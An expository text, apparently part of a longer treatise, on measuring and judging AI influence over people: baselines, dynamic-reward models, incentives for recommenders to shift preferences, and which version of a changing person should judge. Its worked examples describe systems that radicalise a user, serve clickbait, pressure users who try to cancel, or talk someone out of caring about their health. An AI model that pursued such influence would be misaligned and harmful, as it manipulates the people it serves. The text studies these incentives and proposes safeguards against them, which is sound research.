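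Suppose that 20% of users who ask to cancel the language app would stay if the chatbot simply confirmed their request, and that 50% stay after its reply about wasted work. Suppose also that 40% would stay if the reply affected their feelings as usual but didn't change their view of the reasons to stay or cancel. Then 20 of the 30 extra percentage points bypassed users' reasons, and the other 10 depended on changing their view of them. No one can run this experiment directly, because it would require separating two effects of one message on the same person. Researchers can approximate it by asking people how they felt and what they believed, much as De Freitas and colleagues did with guilt and anger.

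The result still depends on whether the diagram groups emotions with reasons. If fear of a stroke is grouped with reasons, health warnings don't count as manipulation, but neither does fearmongering. Otherwise, both count as manipulation.

Lies are a separate problem because they work *through* a person's reasoning. If the chatbot falsely claims that the price will double next month, a sensible user may well decide to keep her subscription, and the diagram shows the same route as for a true warning. So someone must also check whether the user's view of the reasons is accurate, not just whether the message changed it, which amounts to adding Noggle's faulty mental states to the diagram.

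Neither check detects the threat to tell the study group. The embarrassment would be real, the woman is right to expect it, and it gives her a reason to stay. To count the threat as pressure, the model has to represent which harms the chatbot creates. If the app automatically tells study groups whenever a member leaves, the chatbot is giving her information she might want. It is putting pressure on her if it would send the message only because she refused to do as it asked. The difference is whether the group would still have been told if the chatbot had not tried to keep her.

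## Measuring influence against what would have happened anyway

Whether the threat to tell the study group counts as pressure depends on what would have happened without it. Influence also has to be judged this way. People's beliefs, tastes and moods change all the time without AI, so to show that a system has influenced someone, one has to compare the change with a baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise.

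The simplest baseline is the person as they were at the start. Suppose a commuter believes on Monday that a bridge is open, and on Tuesday a news app tells her that the council has closed it. The app has changed her beliefs since Monday, and a developer who penalised every such change would be training the app to keep its readers uninformed. This baseline can also miss influence. Suppose a teenager would have tired of a game by August, but the game's recommendations keep him as keen as he was in May. A comparison with May would show no change.

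*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) calls a user's initial preferences a "very crude" baseline. A better baseline is how the person would have changed anyway, but defining this exactly requires a model in which people change.

### A model of changing people

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide such a model. The usual model of a system that acts step by step, the Markov decision process, scores every action with one fixed reward function. In their dynamic-reward model (DR-MDP), the score depends on the person's cognitive state, which is everything about them that affects how they evaluate outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The model has five parts:

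- *S*, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, each written θ
- *A*, the actions available to the system
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that the world moves to state *s*′ and the person to cognitive state θ′, if they are now in *s* and θ and the system takes action *a*
- *R_θ*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state

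Because *T* covers the world and the person jointly, a single action can change both. The family of reward functions lets a person in one state of mind evaluate what happens to them in another, as someone sober might evaluate what happened to them while they were drunk.

"Cognitive state" is a very broad term. On a literal reading, an assistant changes a person's cognitive state by serving them breakfast, because afterwards they no longer want breakfast. Carroll, Foote and colleagues find it debatable whether hunger or a corrected belief should count as a change in someone's reward function, so whoever applies the model has to decide.

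The baseline is the *inaction policy*, π₀, which always does nothing. Let ξ be the sequence of cognitive states that a person goes through over the horizon. Three definitions follow:

- The *natural reward evolution* is *P*(ξ | π₀), the probability of each possible sequence if the system does nothing.
- A policy π *influences* the person if *P*(ξ | π) ≠ *P*(ξ | π₀).
- A training objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every policy that is optimal for that objective influences the person.

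An incentive in this sense can arise from side effects alone, unlike the instrumental control incentive of Everitt and colleagues. If political posts get the most clicks and also make people angry, every optimal policy leaves the user angrier than doing nothing would, even if the anger does not increase the recommender's reward.

The definition of influence is also neutral. Any difference in the probabilities is enough, so a maths tutor influences its pupils, and so does an app that cheers someone up slightly.

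However, comparing probabilities can miss some influence. Suppose a man is equally likely to take up running or cycling, depending on which of two friends calls him first. Before either friend calls, a fitness app picks one of the two sports at random and tells him to take it up, which he does. His chances of taking up each sport are still even, so by this definition the app has not influenced him, although he took up the sport only because the app told him to.

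### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

The main example in the paper is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. Each outlook comes with its own scores for the system's actions:

| Bob's outlook | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
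|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose training adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, according to his outlook at that step. Training a recommender to maximise clicks over a long horizon does roughly this, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time. A system that always does nothing earns 10 a step, or 10*H* over *H* steps. A system that always shows conspiracy theories earns −100 on the first step, when Bob still has his original outlook, and +100 on every later one, for a total of 100*H* − 200.

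Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and influencing Bob earns 0. Over three, doing nothing earns 30 and influencing him earns 100, and the gap grows by 90 with each additional step. With a horizon of three or more steps, the best policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way. Since doing nothing would have left him as he was, the objective creates an incentive to influence him.

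Three steps of conspiracy theories are worth −300 by Bob's original scores. The definition of influence does not determine which of his outlooks should take priority. The paper uses the same numbers for an AI trainer that nudges a tired woman to exercise, which she resents at first but is glad of afterwards. Both systems have an incentive for influence, though most people would judge them differently.

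### Long horizons and short ones

Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove that long horizons create such incentives under fairly general conditions. Their theorem covers a simplified world with two cognitive states, in which nothing happens by chance, only one particular action changes the person, and the change is permanent. Let *r*₁ be the long-run average reward per step that some policy can earn once the person has changed, and *r*₀ the best long-run average that any policy can earn without changing them. If

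*r*₁ − *r*₀ > ε for some ε > 0,

then every optimal policy changes the person, provided the horizon is long enough.

As with the long video series that starts slowly, the system loses reward only once and gains some at every later step, so even a tiny gain per step eventually outweighs the loss. The theorem does not strictly apply to Bob, who recovers whenever the system does nothing, but the arithmetic is similar. The theorem also assumes that late rewards count as much as early ones. Many learning systems give later rewards less weight, which limits the total gain, so a large enough loss could outweigh it however long the system runs.

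Clickbait shows that short horizons aren't always safer. In the paper's example, a misleading headline gets more engagement now but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers engagement later. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a trusting user gives the recommender 10 points for clickbait and 8 for ordinary news. After clickbait, the user is disillusioned and gives only 3 points for news and 1 for clickbait, until a visit with ordinary news restores their trust.

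A recommender that plans one visit ahead shows the trusting user clickbait, which earns 10 points, rather than news, which earns 8. On the next visit its best option is news, for 3 points, and then it goes back to clickbait, so it averages 6.5 points a visit. A recommender that plans two visits ahead compares news followed by clickbait, worth 18, with clickbait followed by news, worth 13, and starts with news. If it makes a new two-visit plan at every visit, it chooses news each time and averages 8. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and it worked. They add that a longer horizon might also allow a recommender to discover strategies that take many steps, such as getting users addicted.

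It can be hard to tell how long a system's horizon really is. Some recommenders choose each video by predicting how long the user will stay in the app after seeing it. They plan only one step ahead, but the quantity they predict depends on everything the user watches later. If the company keeps retraining such a recommender on fresh data and its predictions are accurate enough, the recommender will converge on the same policy as one trained with a long horizon.

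No general rule connects the length of the horizon with the incentive to influence. The paper constructs a contrived case in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and no even one. A developer who changes the horizon therefore has to check again for each kind of influence that worries them.

### Estimating how people would have changed

Natural change has to be estimated before it can serve as a baseline. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would ideally estimate how a user's preferences would evolve if the user knew about all the available content and could take it all in. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so the researchers instead estimate how preferences would change under a recommender that picks items at random. They call these changes *natural preference shifts*.

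Their method starts from records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. A model estimates a user's current preferences from their history. The researchers assume that people are more likely to choose items they value more, so the model can use this estimate to predict the user's next choice. They train the model until its predictions fit the records. To forecast a new recommender's effect, they let it show items to the model, add the model's simulated choice to the history, and repeat. Running the random recommender in the same way gives the natural shift.

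They then measure how far a recommender has moved someone by looking at the items the person chose. If *x_t* is the item chosen at step *t*, *u_t* the person's actual preferences and *n_t* the preferences they would have had after a natural shift, the distance is the expected value of

Σ (value of *x_t* under *u_t* − value of *x_t* under *n_t*).

If a user values the videos he watches at 8 points each, and would have valued the same videos at 3 after seeing random ones, the distance is 5 points per video. The measure covers only what the user chooses, so if he has also lost his taste for classical music and the recommender never shows him any, that loss is not counted.

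The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences they knew. They made users easier to predict in some regions of the preference space, so that a recommender could raise engagement by shifting their preferences there. The penalised recommender's training objective gave equal weight to the value of the chosen items under the user's actual, initial and natural preferences. The table shows the average totals over ten steps.

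| Recommender | Value under actual preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first recommender gave users what they had come to want, but they would not have wanted it if their preferences had changed naturally. The penalised one gave them items that all three sets of preferences rated well. It scored well on the last two columns, as expected, because it was trained on those quantities. The fall in engagement of about 30% is more informative. The paper describes it as slight, but a company might consider it large.

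A real company would not know its users' true preferences, so the researchers also trained recommenders against the learned model and used it to evaluate them. The penalised recommender still did well by the simulated users' true preferences. But the model overestimated the unpenalised recommender, putting the total of its three values at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. The model ranked the two correctly, which is enough to choose between them but not enough for a regulator who wants to limit how far a recommender may move people.

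### Delicate states

Penalizing a recommender for changing people gives it an incentive to avoid changing them, or even to keep them from changing. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead removes the reward for changing them. It calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate action can easily do harm there). A person's political beliefs might be an example, since designers may have no ethical way to rank them and a system that gained from changing them could do so in harmful ways.

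Training calculates the reward for each action as if the delicate part of the world, *Z*, had developed as it would have under a default action, *d*. The probabilities of the different ways *Z* could have developed under *d* are its *natural distribution*. The system chooses its action, *a*, to maximise the expected value of the reward *U*(*a*, *Z_d*), where *Z_d* is *Z* as it would have been under *d*. This cuts the path in the causal influence diagram that runs from the system's action through *Z* to its reward.

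In one example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets it there late, for a reward of 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The new training scores that plan as if the person were still in the way, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender trained this way could respond to a user's new interest in politics after someone calls an election, but it would get no reward for creating that interest.

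Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate the natural distribution. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a default policy that the designer trusts. If that is too difficult, the designer can use a rule for how people usually change, or assume that they don't change. Everitt and colleagues proposed a version of the last option, a frozen model of the user's original tastes.

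Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not meant to change it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right spots but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically when exposed to many conflicting influences. This is a hypothesis, and proving that a state is stable remains an open problem.

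Their own experiment tested the method without stability, using the news simulation from Krueger and colleagues' work on hidden incentives, in which users become more interested in whatever topics they see. All three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' tastes but did not stop it, and none lost meaningful accuracy. A recommender that predicts well shows people the same topics more often, which strengthens their interest in those topics whether or not the recommender gains anything from the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues cite this result as a reason for their broader definition of an incentive, which counts side effects.

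Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use a recommender that chooses completely at random as their natural baseline. In their simulation, even this recommender shifted users' tastes, roughly in the opposite direction from the recommenders trained for engagement.

### Natural compared with what?

Any possible baseline is a set of conditions that someone chose or that happened to exist. In an invented example, a user's hostility to the opposing political party rises from 50 to 62 points out of 100 during a year on a social media platform.

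| Baseline | Hostility after a year | Platform's apparent influence |
|---|---|---|
| The user's starting point | 50 | +12 |
| No platform | 52 | +10 |
| Random posts | 55 | +7 |
| Newest posts first | 58 | +4 |
| A rival's recommender | 66 | −4 |

Researchers who study how platforms amplify content have used each of the last four baselines, most often the feed that shows the newest posts first. By the strict definition, the platform influences the user in every row, but the effect varies in size and changes direction in the last row.

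Choosing a baseline means deciding what a platform is responsible for. If the baseline is no platform at all, the platform is responsible for everything the user read there, including posts from friends she joined to keep up with. A chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, because it is also a design choice and favours people who post often. Using a rival platform as the baseline treats the industry's normal practice as acceptable, so if every company's recommender made people equally angry, none of them would count as having influenced anyone.

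Carroll, Foote and colleagues face this problem in their clickbait example, where they treat showing ordinary news as equivalent to doing nothing. They call this choice "somewhat arbitrary" and defend it by arguing that a site that ranks posts by upvotes would probably show such news by default. If clickbait were the default, a recommender that showed only ordinary news and kept its users' trust would count as influencing them.

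The measured influence also depends on when the audit starts. If Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories were permanent, an auditor who started a month later would find that he stayed a conspiracy theorist whether or not the system did anything. The auditor would report no influence, because the earlier influence would have become part of Bob's natural state.

Some findings hold up under any reasonable baseline. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the persuasive chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 to 41 percentage points, whether compared with the search page, a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, or random choice. Reporting results against several baselines shows readers when the choice of baseline matters. The same is true for definitions of harm that ask whether someone is worse off than they would otherwise have been.

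### Doing nothing when someone has asked a question

A recommender has plausible defaults, such as a chronological feed. It is much less clear what doing nothing would be for a chatbot when, for example, a man asks it whether a vaccine is safe for his pregnant wife.

Inaction could mean silence or a refusal to answer. In that case, every informative answer influences the person asking, and a clear, accurate one probably influences them most. Silence can also influence them, since they may take it as a sign that something is wrong.

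The baseline could also be a world without the chatbot. The user might then have asked a midwife, and an accurate answer that matched hers would count as very little influence. But he might instead have ended up on an anti-vaccine forum. Compared with that baseline, a true answer from the chatbot changes his beliefs a great deal, while a lie he would have read on the forum anyway hardly changes them. Whether the chatbot influenced him therefore depends on facts about his life that it has no access to.

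Experiments with chatbots often use a plain reply as the baseline. De Freitas and colleagues, for example, compared pleading farewells with one that wished the user a peaceful day. This baseline works because most people would agree on what a plain goodbye looks like. For the vaccine question, the baseline is presumably an honest and competent answer. If such an answer would have left the man 90% confident that the vaccine is safe, and the chatbot's alarming reply leaves him at 30%, the 60-point gap is a sensible measure of how far the reply misled him.

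Unlike inaction, an honest and competent answer is a standard of good conduct, so someone has to decide what meets it. Medical guidance helps with that decision for the vaccine, but if the man asks whether to leave his job, several good answers might push him in different directions. The gap also doesn't show whether the chatbot manipulated him or made a mistake, since a chatbot that got the medical guidance wrong could leave him at 30% too.

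Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice, and advise more caution about influence in settings where defining it is especially hard. For a chatbot, this could mean paying most attention to changes the question did not invite. It can't mean changing people's minds as little as possible, since many people ask questions in order to have their minds changed. The man wanted to know whether the vaccine was safe, so he was asking for a new belief about its safety. If he also leaves the conversation trusting his doctor less and the chatbot more, which he did not ask for, comparing the effect of the chatbot's reply with that of a plain, accurate answer could show whether the reply caused the change.

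## Which version of a changing person should judge

Showing that a chatbot changed someone does not settle whether the change was good, and the person may judge it differently before and after. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant cannot obey both the earlier Alice and the later one.

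Choosing between the earlier and later Alice is harder if the assistant helped change her. Suppose its training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and approves of how the assistant treated her, but the Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified.

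In the dynamic-reward model, a policy is *optimal with respect to θ* if it earns the highest expected total when the person in cognitive state θ scores every step. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist, is in such a situation because the best policy by his original scores never shows him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while the best policy by the scores he would give as a believer always shows them. A change in tastes is not enough to create ambiguity. If a man likes jazz a little before a festival and loves it afterwards, a jazz playlist may be the best choice by both sets of scores.

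### One set of numbers, two stories

Diana, the tired woman with the AI trainer, scores its actions exactly as Bob scores his system's, and the two cases differ only in their names. While she is tired, she wants to be left alone, but once a nudge has energised her, she wants more nudges.

Many people would side with the original Bob but with the energised Diana. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that no rule based only on the numbers can do both, because any such rule will make a single system that meets both people treat them the same way.

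One could object that a better model would include whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll, Foote and colleagues reply that it would be very hard to elicit everything relevant from people, so a system could easily learn the same scores for two cases that call for opposite treatment. Still, their argument does not rule out a formal account of legitimate influence. A model with a separate variable for beliefs could capture the difference between Bob, who comes to believe falsehoods, and Diana, who does not. But someone would have to decide that accurate beliefs matter. The verdict on Diana is also open to dispute, since she may have good reasons to rest, and overriding them would be paternalistic.

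### Eight objectives

A developer still has to choose a training objective, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight. In the table, *R*(*t*; θ) is the score that the person in cognitive state θ gives to step *t*, θ_t is the person's actual state at that step, and *H* is the horizon. Each objective is to maximise the expected value of the quantity listed.

| Objective | What training maximises |
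|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ *R*(*t*; θ_t) |
| Final | Σ *R*(*t*; θ_H), with the person's last state scoring every step |
| Initial | Σ *R*(*t*; θ_0), with their first state scoring every step |
| Natural-shift | Σ *R*(*t*; θ), averaged over the states they would have been in at step *t* under inaction |
| Constrained real-time | The real-time sum, using only policies that don't influence the person |
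| Myopic | *R*(*t*; θ_t) for the current step only |
| Privileged | Σ *R*(*t*; θ*), where the designer chooses θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single sum; every possible self must find the policy at least as good as inaction |

The case for real-time reward is that the self who lives through a moment should judge it. Maximizing real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and it can go against the wishes of every self. In another example from the paper, a person at first scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points. But over four steps, constant inaction earns 20, while influencing the person three times and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 65.

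The extra points come from moving the person into a state with higher scores. If the scores measure happiness, the gain may be real. If they only express what the person wants the system to do, adding them up is like adding marks from a strict teacher to marks from a generous one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues would respect the wish that the person holds both before and after the change.

Final reward uses only the final self's judgement, since people often refine their judgements over time. But ignoring every earlier self gives a system even more freedom to influence people. With a horizon of a single step, showing Bob conspiracy theories earns +100 from the believer he becomes, while leaving him alone earns +10. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because people rate a reply after reading it, and by then it may have flattered them or hidden something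 from them.

Initial reward seems to solve this problem, because a system gains nothing from changing the judge. But it can cause *reward lock-in*, in which the system keeps someone's reward function from changing as it otherwise would. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of Charlie, who initially endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Likewise, if Bob were a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system would keep him one, and if he recovered by chance, it would convert him again. Retraining the system each month on his current preferences might not help, because he would ask for more conspiracy theories each time.

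### The reluctant poet

Maximizing initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't trying to become one, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

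In the paper, the unhappy poet scores his life at −10 a step. The other numbers here are invented. If the assistant encourages Derek one year, he is a poet the next. He scores a year of poetry at +10 while he is ambitious and at −10 once he is a poet. He scores an ordinary year at 0 in either case. If the assistant stops encouraging him, he gives up poetry and becomes ambitious again.

Suppose the assistant encourages him every year for five years. He spends the first year as before and the other four as a poet. This is worth 40 by his initial scores and doing nothing is worth 0, so an assistant trained on initial reward encourages him every year. Those four years are worth −40 by the scores he gives at the time. The assistant gets no reward for changing his preferences, but the life he initially rates most highly is one that changes them. The assistant would behave the same way if he scored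 each year as a poet at −1,000.

Final reward leads to a stranger policy, in which the assistant in effect chooses which version of Derek will judge the earlier years. It encourages him for four years and stops in the fifth. By the end his ambition has returned, so he approves of the four years of poetry and gives them 40 points. If the assistant had continued to the end, he would have been an unhappy poet and given the same years −40.

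Carroll, Foote and colleagues count constant encouragement as undesirable, though not everyone would agree. In their example, Derek wants to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness, and a friend who believed in his talent might well push him. The friend would presumably reconsider after Derek's first miserable year, whereas an assistant trained on his initial reward would keep encouraging him.

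### Trying not to influence anyone

Natural-shift reward scores each step as the person would have scored it at that point if the system had done nothing, which avoids some lock-in. If Charlie would have outgrown his unhealthy patterns of thought anyway, the chatbot is scored from then on as the wiser Charlie would score it. But if Derek would have stayed ambitious on his own, every year is scored as the ambitious Derek would score it, and the assistant makes him a poet. The same problem arises with clickbait. Users who saw only news would have stayed trusting, so natural-shift reward scores every piece of clickbait as a trusting user would, although the users who actually see it are disillusioned and value it far less.

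Constrained real-time reward rules out influence by definition, including influence that would improve the person. An AI tutor could not make a pupil more confident than she would have become without it.

Myopic reward, with its horizon of one step, still permits clickbait and rules out useful plans that take several steps.

With privileged reward, the designer chooses one self as the correct judge. This could be an idealised self, such as the person without cognitive biases, or the person as they would be if they "knew more, thought faster", in the words of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. This works if the designer chooses well, but the dispute is about which self to choose. Privileged reward can also make people less like the chosen self, as it does if the designer privileges the ambitious Derek.

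The next table shows what the best policy does in four of the paper's examples if each person starts in their original state. Where several policies tie, the table lists the least desirable one, as the paper does.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News until the last step | Nudges her |
| Final | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step | News | Nudges her |
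| Initial | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Natural-shift | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait while he or she is trusting | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
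| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her alone |

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid the worst outcomes in all four cases, but only by never departing from the default.

### When every self has a veto

ParetoUD allows influence if every self is content with it. Let *EU_θ*(π) be the expected total score of policy π when the person in state θ scores every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

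*EU_θ*(π) ≥ *EU_θ*(π₀) for every θ in Θ,

where π₀ is the inaction policy. ParetoUD then requires a Pareto-efficient choice among these policies, meaning that no other unambiguously desirable policy is at least as good for every self and better for one. It never compares one self's scores with another's.

ParetoUD can recommend action. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The assistant can persuade Taylor to choose either career, or it can do nothing. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook, and teaching after becoming a teacher, but the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. Persuading Taylor to choose either career therefore satisfies ParetoUD, and doing nothing does not.

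Bob's selves agree on much less. If the system shows him conspiracy theories *k* times in three steps, his original self scores the result at 10(3 − *k*) − 100*k*, or 30 − 110*k*. Inaction scores 30, so the only acceptable value of *k* is zero. By the same calculation, the trainer may not nudge Diana even once. Inaction always passes the test because a policy only has to be at least as good as inaction, but it may be the only policy that passes.

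In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) criticise ParetoUD as so conservative that it would often recommend inaction in practice. They slightly overstate the point by claiming that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, since Taylor's case is a counterexample. But a real person's possible selves probably agree less often than Taylor's do.

Oddly, the veto also extends to selves who may never exist, because Θ contains every state that some policy could produce, including policies that nobody would use. Suppose a maths tutor could humiliate a pupil until she hated maths and gave every lesson a negative score. That possible self could veto ordinary, kind lessons, even if the tutor never humiliated anyone. One remedy is to count only the selves that would arise under the proposed policy or under inaction, but the tired Diana would still have a veto.

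Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, the developer might reconsider whether to build the system. That seems right for a recommender that can only offer Bob conspiracy theories, but less so for Diana's trainer, especially if she installed it herself.

### Wanting to want something else

If Diana did install the trainer, perhaps she wanted to become someone who enjoys exercise. That would be a *meta-preference*, a preference about one's own preferences. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) emphasise meta-preferences and preferences about how one's preferences change. They distinguish permissible preference changes from outright manipulation.

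The dynamic-reward model can express such wishes only indirectly, because its reward functions score what happens in the world and not the change from one cognitive state to another. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest scoring that change too. The tired Diana's reward function could then add points for becoming energised, and the original Bob's could deduct points for becoming a believer, so their cases would no longer have the same numbers.

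A system can also change meta-preferences. Alice at first craved fast food and wished she didn't. The assistant soothed her worries, which removed the wish but left the craving. The economist David George, whose work Carroll, Foote and colleagues discuss, argues that we can still make judgements about welfare as long as people's preferences and meta-preferences don't change together. That may be a fair assumption about ordinary advertising, which might make people want a cigarette without making them glad to want it. It is less safe for a chatbot trained on satisfaction, because users who are at peace with their cravings are likely to be more satisfied than those fighting them.

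### Approval before and after

Another way to ask the person comes from debates about nudging. A government or company nudges people when it steers their choices without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". L. A. Paul and Sunstein later raised a problem for this test when a nudge leads to an experience that changes the person's values. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) explains that such people may approve of the nudge afterwards only because their values have changed. Bob the believer would approve of his conversion for this reason.

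Pettigrew's stronger test requires people to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Bob's conversion fails the test because he objects beforehand, and Derek's career fails it because he regrets it afterwards. A momentary mood is not enough to veto a nudge, because Pettigrew distinguishes a person's values at one moment from an overall judgement that gives some weight to their values at other times. When Diana is tired, she may hate the thought of exercise but still judge, all things considered, that the trainer should nudge her.

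Asking beforehand makes it harder for a system to manufacture approval, but a system could still do it gradually. Suppose someone will approve, both before and after, of any change in their political views of up to one point on a ten-point scale. After ten such changes, they could have moved from one end of the scale to the other, which they would have rejected at the start. Unambiguous desirability is less vulnerable to this because each self judges the whole policy rather than the next step. A system could also win advance approval by misdescribing what the change would be like.

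### Limits on the shaping of approval

Kanwal and Tran combine approval with other safeguards. They propose that a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints they call meta-preferences. One of them, *reflective endorsement*, limits how dissatisfied the person may be when they look back from their final state. On its own, this constraint has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob the believer is not dissatisfied when he looks back.

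A second constraint, *bounded influence*, is meant to catch such cases. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy, and caps the difference both at each step and in total over time. This limits how much approval a system can manufacture, at least if the baseline is sound. But because the formula compares averages, it can miss large changes. Suppose a user would stay at 0 on a political scale from −10 to 10 under the baseline policy, but the system pushes them to −8 or 8 with equal probability. Their expected position is still 0, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the distributions of possible outcomes instead of their averages would fix this.

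The cap also applies to good changes. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's current path involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

Another constraint, *inner coherence*, limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. An assistant could satisfy it either by helping Alice eat in line with her concern for her health or by making her stop caring about her health. The formula measures only how much these layers conflict, so it doesn't favour the first option.

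*Epistemic integrity* separates the cases better. It requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences should not be expected to grow. This would stop the system from converting Bob, whether or not Bob approved, but would still let the trainer nudge Diana. It would not protect Derek, who needn't have any false beliefs about poetry or himself.

The fifth constraint, *empowerment under uncertainty*, favours keeping people's options open when the system is unsure what they want. For Derek, that might mean suggesting a year of evening classes before he gives up his job. Kanwal and Tran don't specify how to measure most of these quantities or where to set the limits, so their proposal is more a list of requirements for a solution than a test a developer could run.

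### Legitimate change

One can also ask whether the change came about legitimately, rather than which self approves of it. In *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of online essays, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Her argument has three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them are problematic and others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to influence these changes.

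Her second requirement reveals a weakness in any test that requires approval in advance. Suppose a man despises immigrants until a new neighbour from abroad becomes his friend. Before they met, he would have objected to changing in this way. An AI system that kept him away from his neighbour for that reason would respect his preferences but prevent what most people would consider moral progress.

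One natural standard for a legitimate change is that the person directs it. A system could not meet this standard by manufacturing the person's approval, because the standard depends on how they came to approve. But self-direction does not always determine which version of a person should judge. Alice was directing her own life when she told the assistant to refuse her later requests, and she may have been doing so again when she asked for fast food. A system could also leave someone feeling in charge while it chose every option they saw.

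Carroll, Foote and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People manage to help friends and relatives in acceptable ways without a theory of which self has authority, so AI assistants might learn to do the same. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those norms. Such norms could provide a standard for what counts as acceptable. For Alice, a norm might require the assistant to remind her of her earlier request and then do as she now asks, and forbid it to talk her out of caring about her health.

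A system can't loosen a norm of this kind by winning over one user, but an assistant with a billion users, including the negotiators, might gradually change what the public considers acceptable.

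## Harm to a person's interests and harm to their autonomy

People who call manipulation harmful may mean either of two things. On the *interests reading*, manipulation leaves its target worse off. For example, an assistant that talks Alice out of caring about her health may shorten her life. On the *autonomy reading*, manipulation wrongs the target through the way it produces their choice, even if the choice turns out well. If an assistant lies to Alice about the benefits of vegetables, she could object to the lie even though it may lengthen her life.

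### Worse off than otherwise

Carroll and colleagues quote a definition by Richens and co-authors, under which an action harms a person overall if and only if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. This is *counterfactual harm*, because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If *W*₁ is the person's welfare after the action and *W*₀ is what it would have been without the action, then the action does harm when *W*₀ > *W*₁, and the amount of harm is *W*₀ − *W*₁.

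Suppose a man's welfare next year would be 60 points out of 100 if his bank's chatbot left him alone. The chatbot frightens him into buying insurance he doesn't need, and the payments lower his welfare to 52, so the chatbot has done him 8 points of harm. But if a salesman would have sold him the same policy a week later, he would have ended up at 52 anyway, and the chatbot has done him no harm. The choice of baseline therefore matters here too.

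The definition applies to each person separately, so an average across people can hide harm to some of them. If a chatbot urges 100 people to take up running, 90 of them might gain 10 points each while 10 with weak hearts lose 40 each. The average gain is 5 points, but the chatbot has harmed 10 people.

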